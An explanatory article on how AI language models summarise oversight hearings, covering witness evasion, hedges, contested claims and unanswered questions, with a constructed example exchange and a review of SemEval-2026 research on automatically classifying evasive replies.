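# How AI summaries of oversight hearings handle evasion, hedging and unanswered questions

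## What happens in a hearing and what a summary can lose

In an oversight hearing, a legislature or another supervising body questions officials, executives or experts on the record. The transcript is often long, and many people who need to know what happened will read only a summary. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write that summary in seconds. But testimony is hard to condense because witnesses avoid questions, qualify their answers and dispute what members put to them. A summary that omits this can turn an unresolved exchange into a confident statement of fact.

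### How a hearing runs

Committees of the US Congress hold hearings to gather opinions on proposed legislation, conduct investigations, and oversee a department or the way it carries out a law, according to *Congressional Hearings*, GovInfo's guide to the government's online collection of transcripts.

Senate committees generally require witnesses to submit a written statement at least a day ahead and then deliver a shortened version aloud, according to *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), a guide by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff. Members often bring questions that their staff have drafted. Most committees rarely put witnesses under oath at legislative hearings, but do so more often in investigations.

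Members then question the witnesses under time limits. In the House, every committee member who wants it gets five minutes with each witness, and the parties usually take turns, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025). A committee can allow longer periods, up to an hour, if both parties get equal time. The Senate has no chamber-wide limit, but several of its committees have set their own. The witness's answers count against the member's time, so a long reply leaves less time for a follow-up, and the next member may well change the subject.

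Legislators use many of their questions to make claims rather than to get information. Rudra, Magleby and Sikdar (2025), in *C-QUERI*, a dataset built from 16,130 congressional hearings, give the example "Isn't it true that your agency failed to act?", which is an accusation phrased as a question. Both questioners and witnesses therefore make disputed claims, and a summary has to show who made each one.

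When time runs out or the witness does not have the answer, members submit "questions for the record", and the witness or the witness's institution replies in writing. Research!America (2026), a health-research advocacy group, describes these as a way to pursue lines of inquiry that the hearing had no time for. Sometimes the system works as intended. In *Answers to Questions for the Record Following a Hearing on Oversight*, the Congressional Budget Office replied to eight representatives who had sent questions after a hearing in November 2025.

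Sometimes the answers take much longer. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Chairs Rodgers and Latta Press NTIA Over Failure to Respond to Congressional Oversight* concerns a federal telecommunications agency that took 107 days to answer questions from a December 2023 hearing, against a two-week deadline. When members asked the agency's head about the delay at another hearing in May 2024, he said he did not know all the details and "would be happy to get back to you". It is hard to establish how often such promises are kept. *Department of Justice* (2022), by Congress's audit office, the GAO, examined how the department handled congressional requests. It could not report response rates for questions for the record, partly because the department had not kept the necessary data and partly because it had omitted data from what it handed over.

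The official text of most congressional hearings appears in print two months to two years after they take place, and some committees' hearings never reach GovInfo. Senate committees must post a transcript or a recording of an open hearing within 21 business days, but a recording alone satisfies the rule. The printed volume may also contain witnesses' written replies to unanswered questions, as the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2015) notes. A summary written in the week of the hearing can't include those replies and can at most report that the witness promised them.

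### How often a question goes unanswered

A non-answer is a reply that does not give the information the questioner asked for, whatever the reason. Examples include "I don't know", a refusal, and an offer to answer in writing later. An evasion is a non-answer or partial answer that avoids the question while appearing to respond to it.

Peter Bull, a psychologist at the University of York, has spent decades measuring how often British politicians answer questions. *Slippery politicians?* (The Psychologist, 2003) contains his best-known figures. Across 33 televised interviews, party leaders such as Margaret Thatcher and Neil Kinnock gave direct answers to an average of 46% of questions. An independent study of other interviews with Thatcher and Kinnock found a rate of 39%. People who were not politicians answered much more often, though this finding is based on only three interviews, with Louise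 Woodward, a British au pair convicted of manslaughter (70%), Diana, Princess of Wales (78%), and Monica Lewinsky (89%).

Bull attributes much of politicians' evasion to the questions they are asked. In the 2001 election campaign, party leaders answered 73% of the questions from members of the public but only 47% of those from professional interviewers. Of the professionals' questions, 58% were ones to which every possible reply would do damage, compared with 19% of the public's. One interviewer asked Tony Blair, four years into his government, whether he was ashamed of British railways, and Blair said he was "not proud" of them. Saying yes would have hurt him and his party, and saying no would not have been credible after a run of accidents and delays.

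All of these were interviews, not hearings, so the rates do not transfer directly. Many hearing witnesses are agency heads, executives or scientists rather than party leaders, but committee members have every reason to ask the damaging kind of question. The setting clearly matters a great deal, since answer rates at Prime Minister's Questions, the weekly session in the House of Commons, are well below those in interviews. Bull reports in *The evasive communicative style of Theresa May* that David Cameron answered between 20 and 23% of the opposition leader's questions there and Theresa May 11%. Those sessions are parliamentary, but much more theatrical than most committee hearings.

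The evidence on hearings themselves is more limited and more complicated. In *Did they answer?*, Ferracane, Durrett and colleagues (2021) took the first 50 question-and-response pairs from each of 20 congressional hearings and had several crowdworkers judge every response. The workers chose among six labels, which combined what the witness did (answered, shifted the question, or said they could not answer) with whether the witness seemed sincere. They disagreed on 53.5% of the 1,000 pairs. Where they agreed, the most common label was a direct answer, at 58%, so they agreed that the witness had answered directly in only about 27% of all pairs. The rest were not all evasions, as many were open to more than one reading. The researchers had also picked long hearings with a single witness because they expected more argument in them, so the sample probably overstates how often answers are evasive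 or ambiguous in an ordinary hearing.

Workers disagreed most often about whether a reply was a direct answer or a dodge. When one witness was pressed about some emails and said, "We have never said we would not provide those," a worker who liked the witness called this a direct answer, and a worker who did not called it evasion. Workers agreed much more on what the witness had done than on why (0.65 against 0.38, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). This is a good reason to define a non-answer without reference to motive, since a summariser can often establish that a reply lacks a date, a number or a yes, but can seldom establish that the witness meant to hide it.

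*The analysis of political equivocation by British political leaders* (Bull, 2025) lists 43 techniques for not replying. *SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tests software with nine labels, which cover explicit replies as well as ways of avoiding one. A witness can avoid a question openly, by declining to answer, or covertly, by answering a slightly altered version of it. Covert avoidance is probably more dangerous for a summariser, because the reply looks like an answer and contains real information.

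### Hedges, contested claims and attribution

A witness may answer a question without committing to much. A hedge is a word or phrase that lowers the speaker's commitment to a claim, such as "I believe" or "may". In one of the hearings that Ferracane and colleagues used, a member asked whether the FBI had known about a Reddit post before it offered someone immunity. The witness said that the team had looked at the post but added, "I don't know whether they knew about it before then or not." A summary reporting only that the FBI team had examined the post would be accurate, but it would leave out the witness's uncertainty about timing, which was what the member had asked about.

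A contested claim is a statement that one participant makes and another disputes, or that the record leaves unsettled. Attribution is the part of a sentence that identifies whose claim it is, such as "according to the memo" or "the senator alleged". If a summary drops the attribution, it presents an allegation as a finding.

Faithfulness is the degree to which a summary contains only what its source supports and preserves the source's certainty and attribution. A faithful summary can still have omissions, which are important things in the source that the summary leaves out. For example, it can leave out the most important exchange of a hearing even if every sentence in it is true.

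### How a language model shortens a transcript

The simplest way to summarise a text by computer is to copy out its most important sentences. Because these are copied whole, a witness's "I believe" is kept. Language models usually write new sentences instead. The model receives the transcript and an instruction, such as to summarise it in 200 words, and writes its reply one word or part of a word at a time. At each step it calculates which continuations are likely, given the transcript, the instruction and what it has written so far, and adds one of them. It learned what is likely from enormous quantities of human writing, and then from further training on the kinds of response that people prefer. Nothing in this procedure compares the finished sentences with the transcript, though a user can ask the model to do so as an additional step.

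The length limit also forces a summary to drop most of the wording. In the hearings that Ferracane and colleagues sampled, an average question and its response came to about 128 words and punctuation marks, so 50 exchanges made roughly 6,400. A 200-word summary of those 50 exchanges has four words for each, fewer than the six in a short hedged answer such as "I believe some evaluations were run".

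A summary has to leave words out, and some are much easier to remove than others. Without "I believe" and "some", that sentence is shorter, still grammatical and still about evaluations, but removing "evaluations" would leave no sentence at all. Words such as "may", "reportedly" and "according to" indicate how far to trust a passage and whom to hold responsible for it, but not what it is about, so they look like padding to a writer asked for the main points in little space. Human writers of headlines and abstracts cut them too, and models have learned from a great many headlines and abstracts.

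Non-answers are even harder to summarize, because the transcript may contain no phrase that marks them. To report one, the model has to compare what the member asked for with what the witness supplied, notice what is missing, and write something like "did not say whether", which nobody in the hearing said. By contrast, the model can copy the commitment to safety directly from the transcript.

We can infer the likely direction of the errors from this reasoning, but not their frequency. The errors are not inevitable, because keeping "may" adds only one word to a summary and a model can follow an instruction to keep it.

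### One exchange, summarised five ways

The following exchange is constructed. No such hearing took place.

A committee member asks the head of a technology company, "Did your company test this system before you released it in March?" The witness replies, "Congresswoman, we have a deep commitment to safety. It guides everything we build." The member tries again, "I asked whether you tested it before release." The witness says, "I believe some evaluations were run. I don't have the dates with me, but I'm happy to send them to your office." The member holds up a document and says, "I have an internal memo here. It says your safety team asked for six more weeks and you turned them down." The witness answers, "I would dispute that. That memo is one employee's draft, and it doesn't describe what happened." The member's five minutes then run out.

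A faithful summary might read:

> The witness did not say whether the company had tested the system before its March release, despite being asked twice. The witness spoke of a commitment to safety, said they believed that "some evaluations were run" and offered to send the dates. The member, citing an internal memo, said the company had refused to give its safety team six more weeks. The witness disputed this and called the memo one employee's draft.

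"Did not say" is defensible because the witness never said the evaluations came before the release, which was the point of the question. A generous listener might still hear the second reply as a cautious yes, so the summary also quotes the witness's words for readers to judge. If there were room for only one sentence, the summary's first sentence would be enough.

Now the four faulty versions. In the *dropped exchange*, the summary passes over the episode altogether:

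> The witness described the company's products and its plans for the coming year, and took questions on cost, hiring and safety.

If the rest of the hearing did cover those subjects, checking every word of this version against the transcript would turn up no error. But a committee aide who relied on it would not know that there was still a question to pursue.

A *non-answer turned into a position* is more misleading, because the reader comes away believing that the subject has been dealt with:

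> The witness defended the company's testing before release, stressing its deep commitment to safety.

The witness did not defend any testing. The model combined the topic of the member's question with the sentiment of the witness's reply to produce a position that nobody expressed.

With the *lost hedge*, the damage is a matter of a few small words:

> The witness said that the company had evaluated the system and would send the committee the dates.

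The summary omits "I believe" and "some". It also names the company as the evaluator, although the witness left open who did the evaluating. Most readers will assume that the evaluation happened before the release, because there would otherwise be little reason to mention it. If, when the dates arrive, they turn out to be in April, the summary will be false even though the witness said nothing false.

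The last fault, the *disputed memo turned into fact*, runs against the witness:

> The company released the system in March after refusing its safety team's request for six more weeks.

The summary omits both the attribution to the memo and the witness's denial, so an allegation that the hearing left unsettled now reads like a finding of the committee. The same mistake can favour the company. If the summary had said the witness "clarified" that the memo was only one employee's draft, it would have presented the company's side of the dispute as fact.

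## What a faithful summary should say about a non-answer

A summary can be accurate in every sentence and still mislead readers about whether a witness answered. Suppose that a summary of the constructed exchange about the technology company says only this:

> On testing before the March release, the witness said that the company has a deep commitment to safety, which guides everything it builds.

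The witness did say that in reply to the question. But many readers will conclude that the company tested the system before releasing it, which nobody in the hearing said.

### How a true sentence suggests an answer

The philosopher Paul Grice called this kind of unspoken message an implicature, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* (2005) defines as "something meant, implied, or suggested distinct from what is said". Grice assumed that people in a conversation are trying to cooperate. The course handout *Grice's System* lists the maxims that follow from this, including being as informative as the conversation requires, not saying what you believe to be false, and being relevant. *Grice's Cooperation Principle and Conversational Maxims* explains that when a remark seems irrelevant, the hearer looks for inferences that would make it relevant, and that a speaker can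 exploit this.

In the constructed exchange, the member asked whether the company tested the system, and the witness talked about a commitment to safety. Taken literally, that doesn't answer the question. But a listener who assumes the reply is relevant will look for a connection between the commitment and testing, and the obvious one is that the commitment led the company to test. The listener therefore infers a "yes", which the witness can later deny having said.

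Grice's maxims can also lead to the opposite conclusion. "Yes, in February" would have been shorter and far more informative than a statement about values, so a listener may suspect that the witness couldn't say it. Which inference people draw probably depends on how clearly they remember the question. The member remembered it and asked again, but someone who reads only the phrase "on testing before the March release" has much less reason to be suspicious.

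Readers also expect a summary to contain what they need to know, so if it doesn't mention that a question went unanswered, they tend to assume the witness answered it. I think this is more serious than being misled by the witness, because people expect some evasiveness from a witness under pressure but not from a summary.

The US Supreme Court considered a non-answer of this kind in *Bronston v. United States* (1973). At a bankruptcy hearing, a lawyer asked the film producer Samuel Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He replied, "The company had an account there for about six months, in Zurich." Bronston had also had a personal account in Geneva for nearly five years. The Court unanimously overturned his perjury conviction, because his reply was literally true and it was the lawyer's job to notice that it did not answer the question. A summary that quoted only the reply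 would have given readers the false impression that he had never had a personal account. If it had said "He did not say whether he had ever had a personal account," readers would have avoided that mistake and known what to ask next.

### Should a summary report only what people said?

There is a good argument that a summariser should report what people said and leave readers to decide whether it was an answer. Calling a reply evasive is a judgement, and the crowdworkers in the congressional study by Ferracane and colleagues sometimes based that judgement on whether they liked the witness.

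Official recorders already work this way. *Erskine May*, the standard guide to procedure in the UK Parliament, describes Hansard, the official report of debates, as substantially verbatim. Its editors may cut repetitions and correct obvious mistakes, but the report "leaves out nothing that adds to the meaning of the speech". The rules of the US House of Representatives similarly require a committee's hearing transcript to be substantially verbatim, with only technical, grammatical and typographical corrections. Neither rule requires anyone to decide whether a witness answered, because the full question is printed directly above the reply.

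A summary can do the same if it has enough room:

> Asked twice whether the company had tested the system before its March release, the witness spoke of a commitment to safety and said they believed "some evaluations were run". They offered to send the dates.

This doesn't characterise the witness's replies at all, and a reader can still see that something is missing. But it works only because it includes the question and the fact that the member had to repeat it. Cut it to 16 words and the question is likely to go:

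> The witness stressed the company's commitment to safety and believed that some evaluations had taken place.

This still reports only what the witness said, but now it is misleading. The summariser has also judged that the reply mattered more than the question.

The opposing view is that a summary misreports the hearing if it doesn't mention that a question went unanswered. Its supporters can point out that the missing answer is a fact about the record, which anyone can check by searching the replies for a statement that testing came before release. Reporting it need not take more space. "The witness did not say whether the company had tested the system before its March release" is also 16 words long, and a committee aide would learn much more from it.

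It is hard to decide which questions to treat this way. Rudra and colleagues pointed out that many questions in hearings are really accusations. If a member asks, "Isn't it true that your agency failed to act?" and the witness talks about something else, a summary saying the witness "did not say whether the agency had failed to act" makes a rhetorical attack look like a request for information. A member could also fill a summary with non-answers by asking things no witness could know, or by interrupting every reply.

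A summary can sound neutral and still imply that a disputed claim is true. "The witness did not say why the company had turned down its safety team" implies that the company did turn the team down, which the witness disputed. "Whether" usually avoids this problem, while "why", "when" and "how" often imply that the questioner's version of events is correct.

I think the second view is right about questions that ask for specific information and that the witness had a fair chance to answer. For those questions, a summary should report what was left unanswered, but the first view is right that it should not say what that reveals about the witness.

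### Why "evaded" is usually the wrong word

Research on equivocation, the academic term for vague, tangential or otherwise not straightforward replies, gives a further reason for restraint. In the 1980s the Canadian psychologist Janet Bavelas and colleagues argued that people equivocate mainly because of the situation they are in, not because they are dishonest. In one of their experimental scenarios, a friend has given you a gift you dislike and asks what you think of it. The truth would hurt your friend and a compliment would be a lie, so people tend to answer vaguely. People who faced no such conflict replied clearly.

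Peter Bull applied this theory to politicians, so he counted how many of an interviewer's questions would damage the politician whatever the reply. The sociologist Steven Clayman studied how public figures resist questions in news interviews. He separated two measures: how far a reply falls short of what the interviewer asked for, and how far it moves to a different subject. A witness who says "I can't discuss that" falls short without changing the subject, while a witness who talks at length about the company's values falls short and also changes the subject.

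Evasion can still do harm. Thomas and colleagues, who review this literature, describe non-straightforward replies as a countermeasure to accountability and say that evasive techniques are learned. A witness may avoid a direct answer because the truth is embarrassing, which is when a committee most needs one. But the theory does undermine the inference that a witness who did not answer a question is hiding something.

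Some non-answers are justified. A witness may be protecting legally privileged advice, be unable to discuss classified material in an open session, or not know the answer. The head of a large company, for example, might not remember when a particular evaluation took place. Thomas and colleagues' labels reflect this by separating dodging from declining to answer, claiming ignorance and asking for clarification. "Claims ignorance" is a sensible label because a transcript shows that a witness claimed not to know, but rarely shows whether that was true.

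Different wordings therefore need different support from the transcript:

| Wording | What the transcript needs to contain | Does it fit the question about testing? |
|---|---|---|
| "did not say whether" | A question seeking a particular fact, and a reply without it | Yes |
| "said they did not know" | The witness's own statement that they did not know | No. The witness said only that they did not have the dates with them |
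| "declined to answer, citing…" | An open refusal and the reason for it | No |
| "refused to answer" | An open refusal, ideally maintained after the member pressed the point | No |
| "evaded the question" | Evidence that the witness understood the question, could have answered it and chose not to | No |

A transcript rarely contains enough evidence to say that a witness evaded a question. If a member accuses the witness of evasion, the summary can attribute the accusation to that member.

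"Did not say" is not perfectly neutral either, because it implies that the witness could have answered. The summary should include any reason the witness gave, and should note if the member's time ran out before the witness could reply. The phrase can also be too gentle. If a witness openly refuses to answer the same question five times, "did not say" alone makes the refusal sound accidental. Adding "despite being asked five times" or "and gave no reason" corrects this with facts that readers can check.

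Replies that might be answers, such as "I believe some evaluations were run", are harder to summarize. Annotators agree less about these than about plain answers and open refusals. The summary should quote such a reply next to the question, because any paraphrase is likely to remove the ambiguity.

### What AI developers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI reorganised the current version, released on October 29, 2026, around five values, according to its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One is honesty and transparency, which means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Another is care, which includes doing work that people can rely on.

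Both values seem to favour telling the reader when a witness didn't answer a question, but they are very general. A model can be fully open about its own uncertainty and still leave a witness's uncertainty out of its summary.

Under the October 2025 version of the Spec, from OpenAI (2025), the model may summarise or translate restricted or sensitive text that a user supplies, but it "should only output material drawn from the user's own input". This rule is meant to stop the model from adding dangerous details to material the user already has, and it doesn't cover what a faithful summary may leave out. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the current Spec with the old one and found them similar in philosophy and practice, so later revisions probably matter little here.

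OpenAI has been more specific about politics. Its *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) states that ChatGPT "shouldn't have political bias in any direction" and should be objective by default, "with the user in control". Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the principles in the February 2025 Model Spec, which include assuming an objective point of view and being able to present perspectives from anywhere on a spectrum of opinion.

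In a hearing, a model should presumably apply the same test to every witness, whichever party they belong to or are supported by. A summary shouldn't describe one side's witness as having "evaded" and the other's as having "clarified" if their replies were equally incomplete. But being even-handed doesn't require reporting the same number of non-answers for each side. If one witness answered every question and another answered none, a summary that made them look equally responsive would be wrong.

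The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude addresses the problem more directly. It tells Claude not to intentionally create false impressions through technically true statements or selective framing, and to prefer neutral terms to loaded ones on political subjects. The sentence about the company's deep commitment to safety is a technically true statement that creates a false impression. But the rule covers only intentional false impressions, and a model may leave out the unanswered question just to save space.

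These documents describe the companies' goals, and OpenAI acknowledges that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports.

### Summaries that are neither faithful nor unfaithful

Researchers who test summaries usually ask people to mark each one as faithful or unfaithful. A sentence like the one about the commitment to safety is hard to mark this way, because it reports the witness's words accurately but is unfaithful if readers take it to mean that the company tested the system.

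Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues (2025) propose a third category for such cases in *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?*. They call a summary ambiguous if it has more than one correct interpretation, given the source, and those interpretations lead to opposite verdicts on its faithfulness. One of their examples is a news summary that says Angela Merkel spoke "after US President Donald Trump's comments on climate change and Brexit". The summary is faithful if it means that she spoke after Brexit and after Trump's comments on climate change, but not if it means that Trump had commented on both subjects.

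The researchers added the category because annotators who read a sentence differently will disagree about its faithfulness however careful they are, and a model that picks the less common reading will lose marks. When they removed the ambiguous sentences from their test, the models' verdicts agreed better with the human ones.

Linguists examined 770 sentences from meeting summaries, and 131 (17%) were ambiguous under the final labels. This count depends a good deal on who is judging. Agreement between the linguists was only about 0.40 at first, where 1 is perfect, and reached about 0.73 after two experts reviewed every case. The meetings are much closer to hearings than news articles are, but the study did not look at non-answers separately.

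The researchers sorted the ambiguities into 16 types, and several are familiar from testimony. In one example, the source reported good evidence that medical cannabis relieves chronic pain and some other symptoms, but little or none that it works for conditions such as depression. The summary kept the caveat that there was "limited or no convincing evidence that it works" but didn't say for what, so readers can easily apply it to the wrong claim.

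To find ambiguous sentences automatically, the researchers had several copies of a language model debate each one. Half began by arguing that the sentence was faithful and half that it was not. If both sides made sound arguments, another copy labeled the sentence ambiguous. This method reached 71.4% balanced accuracy, compared with 59.3% for a model given only the list of types and 50% for guessing. The researchers used Llama 3 70B, a 2024 model, so current models may well do better.

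One of the 16 types covers deductions that readers can't trace directly to a sentence in the source, and it would need to be applied carefully to hearings. "The witness did not say whether the company had tested the system" is such a deduction because it rests on the whole exchange rather than any one line. An evaluator who looks for a matching sentence won't find one, and might mark down the most useful sentence in the summary.

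The category also doesn't help when a summary leaves out an exchange entirely. Koupaee and colleagues count a summary as faithful if the source supports what it says, and one of their guidelines for the debates is that a summary sentence need not "cover all aspects of the document". That is reasonable for judging single sentences, but it doesn't account for omissions.

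## Tests of whether models recognise a non-answer

To report that a witness did not answer, a model has to recognise that the reply lacked what the member asked for. Researchers have tested this ability separately from summarising, by having models label one reply to one question at a time. The best system now separates clear replies from unclear ones fairly reliably. But models often mistake one kind of unclear reply for another, and some of those mistakes would lead to an evasion being reported as an answer. Nearly all of this evidence comes from interviews with US presidents.

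### Nine kinds of reply

Most of these tests use the labels of Thomas and colleagues, who sort replies into three levels of clarity. A clear reply gives the information in the form requested. An ambivalent reply looks like a valid answer but can be interpreted in more than one way. In a clear non-reply, the speaker openly declines to give the information, claims not to have it, or asks what the question means.

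The three levels divide into nine labels. The examples below are invented replies to the question from the constructed exchange, "Did your company test this system before you released it in March?"

| Clarity level | Label | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clear reply | Explicit: states the information requested | "Yes, in February." |
| Ambivalent | Implicit: gives the information without stating it | "Nothing leaves our building untested." |
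| Ambivalent | General: too vague for the question | "We test our systems at many stages." |
| Ambivalent | Partial: covers only part of what the question asked | "We tested the voice features." |
| Ambivalent | Dodging: ignores the question | "I'm proud of what our engineers have built." |
| Ambivalent | Deflection: starts on the subject, then makes a different point | "Testing is vital, which is why Congress should fund it." |
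| Clear non-reply | Declining to answer | "I can't discuss that during a lawsuit." |
| Clear non-reply | Claims ignorance | "I don't know." |
| Clear non-reply | Clarification: asks what the question means | "Which system do you mean?" |

The ambivalent level, one of the three, includes both answers and non-answers. "Nothing leaves our building untested" and "I'm proud of what our engineers have built" are both ambivalent replies, but only the first implies that the company tested the system. A model can therefore get the clarity level right without identifying whether the witness answered. In a summary, "the witness indicated that the company had tested the system" would be a fair account of the first reply but a fabrication if used for the second.

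Replies can also fit several labels. In the constructed exchange, the witness's "deep commitment to safety" is a dodge if safety in general counts as a new subject and a deflection if it doesn't. "I believe some evaluations were run" could be implicit, general or partial. *PolERo* (2026), a dataset of political evasion in Romanian, nonetheless uses the same nine labels, with definitions and borderline cases that a linguist adapted for the language.

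### The presidential interviews

Thomas and colleagues used the White House website to collect 287 interviews with George W. Bush, Barack Obama, Donald Trump and Joe Biden from 2006 to 2023. Interviewers often ask several things at once, so the researchers used ChatGPT to split these questions and match each part to the relevant part of the reply, which produced 3,445 question-answer pairs.

Three annotators, supervised by a political science expert, checked the splits against the original interviews and labelled each pair. The researchers included 31 deliberately misleading versions to test whether the annotators were relying on ChatGPT's versions alone, and the annotators were generally not misled.

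Ambivalent replies make up 59% of the training data, clear replies 31% and clear non-replies 10%. Dodging alone accounts for about a fifth of the pairs, twice the share of clear non-replies. A summariser that detected only open refusals and statements such as "I don't know" would therefore miss most cases where a president failed to give the requested information.

Splitting the questions makes the test easier than summarising a hearing, where a member may ask three things in a row and get an answer to one of them. Even after the splitting, models tested on this data in 2024 scored up to 0.16 lower on the F1 scale, explained below, for questions that had been part of a longer one.

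By 2026 the original test questions were public, so the organisers of a new competition extracted 237 more pairs from 43 interviews. Because time was limited, two people annotated each pair instead of three.

### How the competition scored its entries

The competition was part of SemEval, a long-running series of tests for language software. The 124 registered teams could predict the three clarity levels, the nine labels, or both. The organisers ranked them by macro-F1 because the categories differ so much in size.

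Suppose that a system labels 100 replies, in roughly the proportions of the training data, with these results:

| Kind of reply | Number in the sample | Correctly labelled | Wrongly given this label | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear reply | 30 | 27 | 3 | 0.90 |
| Ambivalent | 60 | 57 | 11 | 0.89 |
| Clear non-reply | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0.33 |

The system labels 86 of the 100 replies correctly but misses eight of the ten clear non-replies. The F1 score for each category is twice the number of correct labels, divided by the number of replies that belong in the category plus the number the system assigned to it. For clear non-replies, that is 4 divided by 12, or 0.33. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the three category scores, here 0.71, so failing on a rare category lowers it as much as failing on a common one.

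Syed and Pedersen (2026), in *Duluth at SemEval-2026 Task 6*, calculated that a system that called every reply ambivalent would be right 67% of the time on the older test set of 308 pairs, but would have a macro-F1 of only 0.27.

### How well the systems did

The winning team, TeleAI, scored 0.89 on the three clarity levels and 0.68 on the nine labels. (Thomas and colleagues give 0.85 as the top clarity score in one passage, but on their leaderboard that is the score of the two runners-up.) The second-best team on the nine labels scored 0.61, and the median was about 0.52.

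In 2024, ChatGPT scored 0.41 on clarity when given instructions but no examples, and a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama scored 0.68 after further training on the interviews. The rise from 0.41 to 0.89 exaggerates the progress, because the older scores compare each prediction with a single correct label, while the competition accepted any label that at least one annotator had chosen. The new pairs also seem to be easier, since Syed and Pedersen's system scored 0.66 on the old set and 0.76 on the new one.

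Tran and Dinh (2026), in *ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 6*, report that the organisers later revised their best baselines to 0.82 for clarity and 0.57 for the nine labels. Against those figures, TeleAI's lead is much smaller, at 0.07 for clarity and 0.11 for the nine labels. The revised figure is the better comparison for the nine labels because the original baseline of 0.68, which TeleAI only matched, appears to be a clarity score that the researchers derived from the nine labels.

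TeleAI's result also required an elaborate system that few people who summarise hearings will have. Sage and Greco (2026), in *KCLarity at SemEval-2026 Task 6*, tried something closer to ordinary chatbot use. They gave GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from late 2025, a description of the labels and no examples, and it scored 0.74 on clarity and 0.50 on the nine labels. Another team reached 0.85 on clarity with the same model by making it recheck its less confident decisions, to see whether replies it had called clear were really ambiguous and whether replies it had called ambivalent were really direct. Much of the difference between good and mediocre results therefore came from the procedure rather than the model. Newer models may well need less help.

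### Why the winner identified the type of evasion first

TeleAI had its model label the type of each reply, then used the table to convert that label into a clarity level, instead of asking the model directly whether the reply was clear. A dodge, for instance, counted as ambivalent. The model first sorted each reply into one of four groups: declining to answer, claiming ignorance, asking for clarification, and everything else. It also rated its confidence. If it put a reply in one of the first three groups without high confidence, a second prompt supplied definitions, warnings about easily confused labels, and examples of borderline cases. A third step divided "everything else" into the six remaining labels.

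Thomas and colleagues infer that specific kinds of evasion are easier to reason about than clarity in general. This is plausible, because judging whether a reply is "ambivalent" depends largely on overall impression, while judging whether it is partial requires the model to compare the information requested with the information given. Some errors also don't affect the result, since a model that confuses a dodge with a deflection still arrives at the same clarity level.

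Four of the top seven teams on clarity used this approach, but those teams differed in many other ways. *CLaC at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Turk, Miquet-Westphal and Kosseim, 2026) provides better evidence. The team's version of GPT-5 still predicted only the three clarity levels, but its score rose from 0.64 to about 0.72 after they refined the prompt, mainly by adding the kinds of evasion to each level's definition. The detailed definitions may therefore matter more than the order of the steps.

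Sage and Greco found that smaller models that learn from labelled examples instead of written definitions gained almost nothing from predicting the type of evasion before clarity. Their best one scored 0.661 this way and 0.658 when it predicted clarity directly, a difference well within the variation between runs.

### What the annotators disagreed about

All three annotators labelled the same 317 pairs, so Thomas and colleagues could measure their agreement using kappa, a statistic on which 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.97 between clear replies and clear non-replies, so the annotators almost never mistook a refusal for an answer. In the figures that Sage and Greco cite, it was 0.71 between clear non-replies and ambivalent replies, and 0.65 between clear and ambivalent replies. Some of the nine labels were even harder to tell apart, with a kappa of only 0.43 between general and implicit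 replies.

When the three annotators disagreed, the majority's label counted as the ground truth, and the expert settled three-way splits. If two annotators thought a reply ambivalent and one thought it clear, a model that called it clear was wrong on the older test, even though a trained annotator had read it the same way. The competition accepts any annotator's label, which is fairer to the systems but also raises their scores.

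Human disagreement doesn't explain all of the errors, though. On the older test set, Sage and Greco found that GPT-5.2's label matched that of at least one of the three annotators for only 48% of the pairs.

A test that uses these labels to judge summaries of hearings should mark a summary wrong if it presents an open refusal as an answer. But some careful readers might agree with a summary that presents a vague reply as a cautious yes, so the test should allow more than one verdict in that case.

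### Replies that sound like answers

Syed and Pedersen, of the University of Minnesota Duluth, looked closely at their system's mistakes. They trained DeBERTa-V3-base on the interviews plus artificial examples of the rarer categories. The model has 184 million parameters, far fewer than the models behind chatbots, and cannot write a summary. Its clarity score of 0.76 was around the middle of the leaderboard.

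The system got 55 of the 237 new pairs wrong. It labelled 20 ambivalent replies as clear replies and 16 clear replies as ambivalent. It never labelled a clear non-reply as a clear reply, although it labelled 12 of the 35 clear non-replies as ambivalent.

Several of the ambivalent replies that the system called clear were confident or detailed. In 2006, an interviewer asked the president whether he had a specific target for reducing violence. His reply, "Enough for the Government to succeed," sounds decisive but contains no target. In 2016, an interviewer asked whether the president would consider a recess appointment, which bypasses a Senate vote, if his nominee didn't get a hearing. The president talked about the normal process and said he expected hearings and a vote, but didn't say yes or no. The researchers think the firm tone and the detail misled the system.

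A system can also mistake a clear reply for an unclear one. In a 1953 interview, the questioner said that the president had described something as a billion-dollar steal. The president replied, "You left off two zeros. It's a hundred billion dollars." The annotators considered this a clear reply, but the system called it ambivalent. Witnesses at hearings often answer by correcting the question. For example, if a member says that an agency ignored 50 complaints, the agency head might reply that the true number is five. A summary that reported this as a non-answer would be unfair to the witness.

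Syed and Pedersen's explanations are reasonable, but they come from reading examples after the fact. To test them, someone would need to rewrite the same replies in a hesitant tone, or without the extra detail, and see whether the labels changed.

### Do larger models make the same mistakes?

Larger models do better at recognising clear non-replies. On the older test set, Turk and colleagues compared eight small trained models, voting together, with a group of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3. The small models found 16 of the 23 clear non-replies and the large models found 20. Both groups' most common mistake was to confuse clear and ambivalent replies, the distinction on which the annotators also agreed least.

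Tran and Dinh's results are more worrying for summaries. Their best system on the older test set was Grok-4-Fast, with step-by-step reasoning and an example of each label. It found 75% of the replies in which a president declined to answer and 88% of those in which he claimed not to know, but only 19% of the dodges. It most often mislabelled dodges as "implicit", which means that the speaker had given the information indirectly. It also labelled 42% of the implicit replies as explicit. Tran and Dinh suggest that the model often treated a reply as direct just because it was on topic, and that step-by-step reasoning can lead a model to find specific meaning in vague language.

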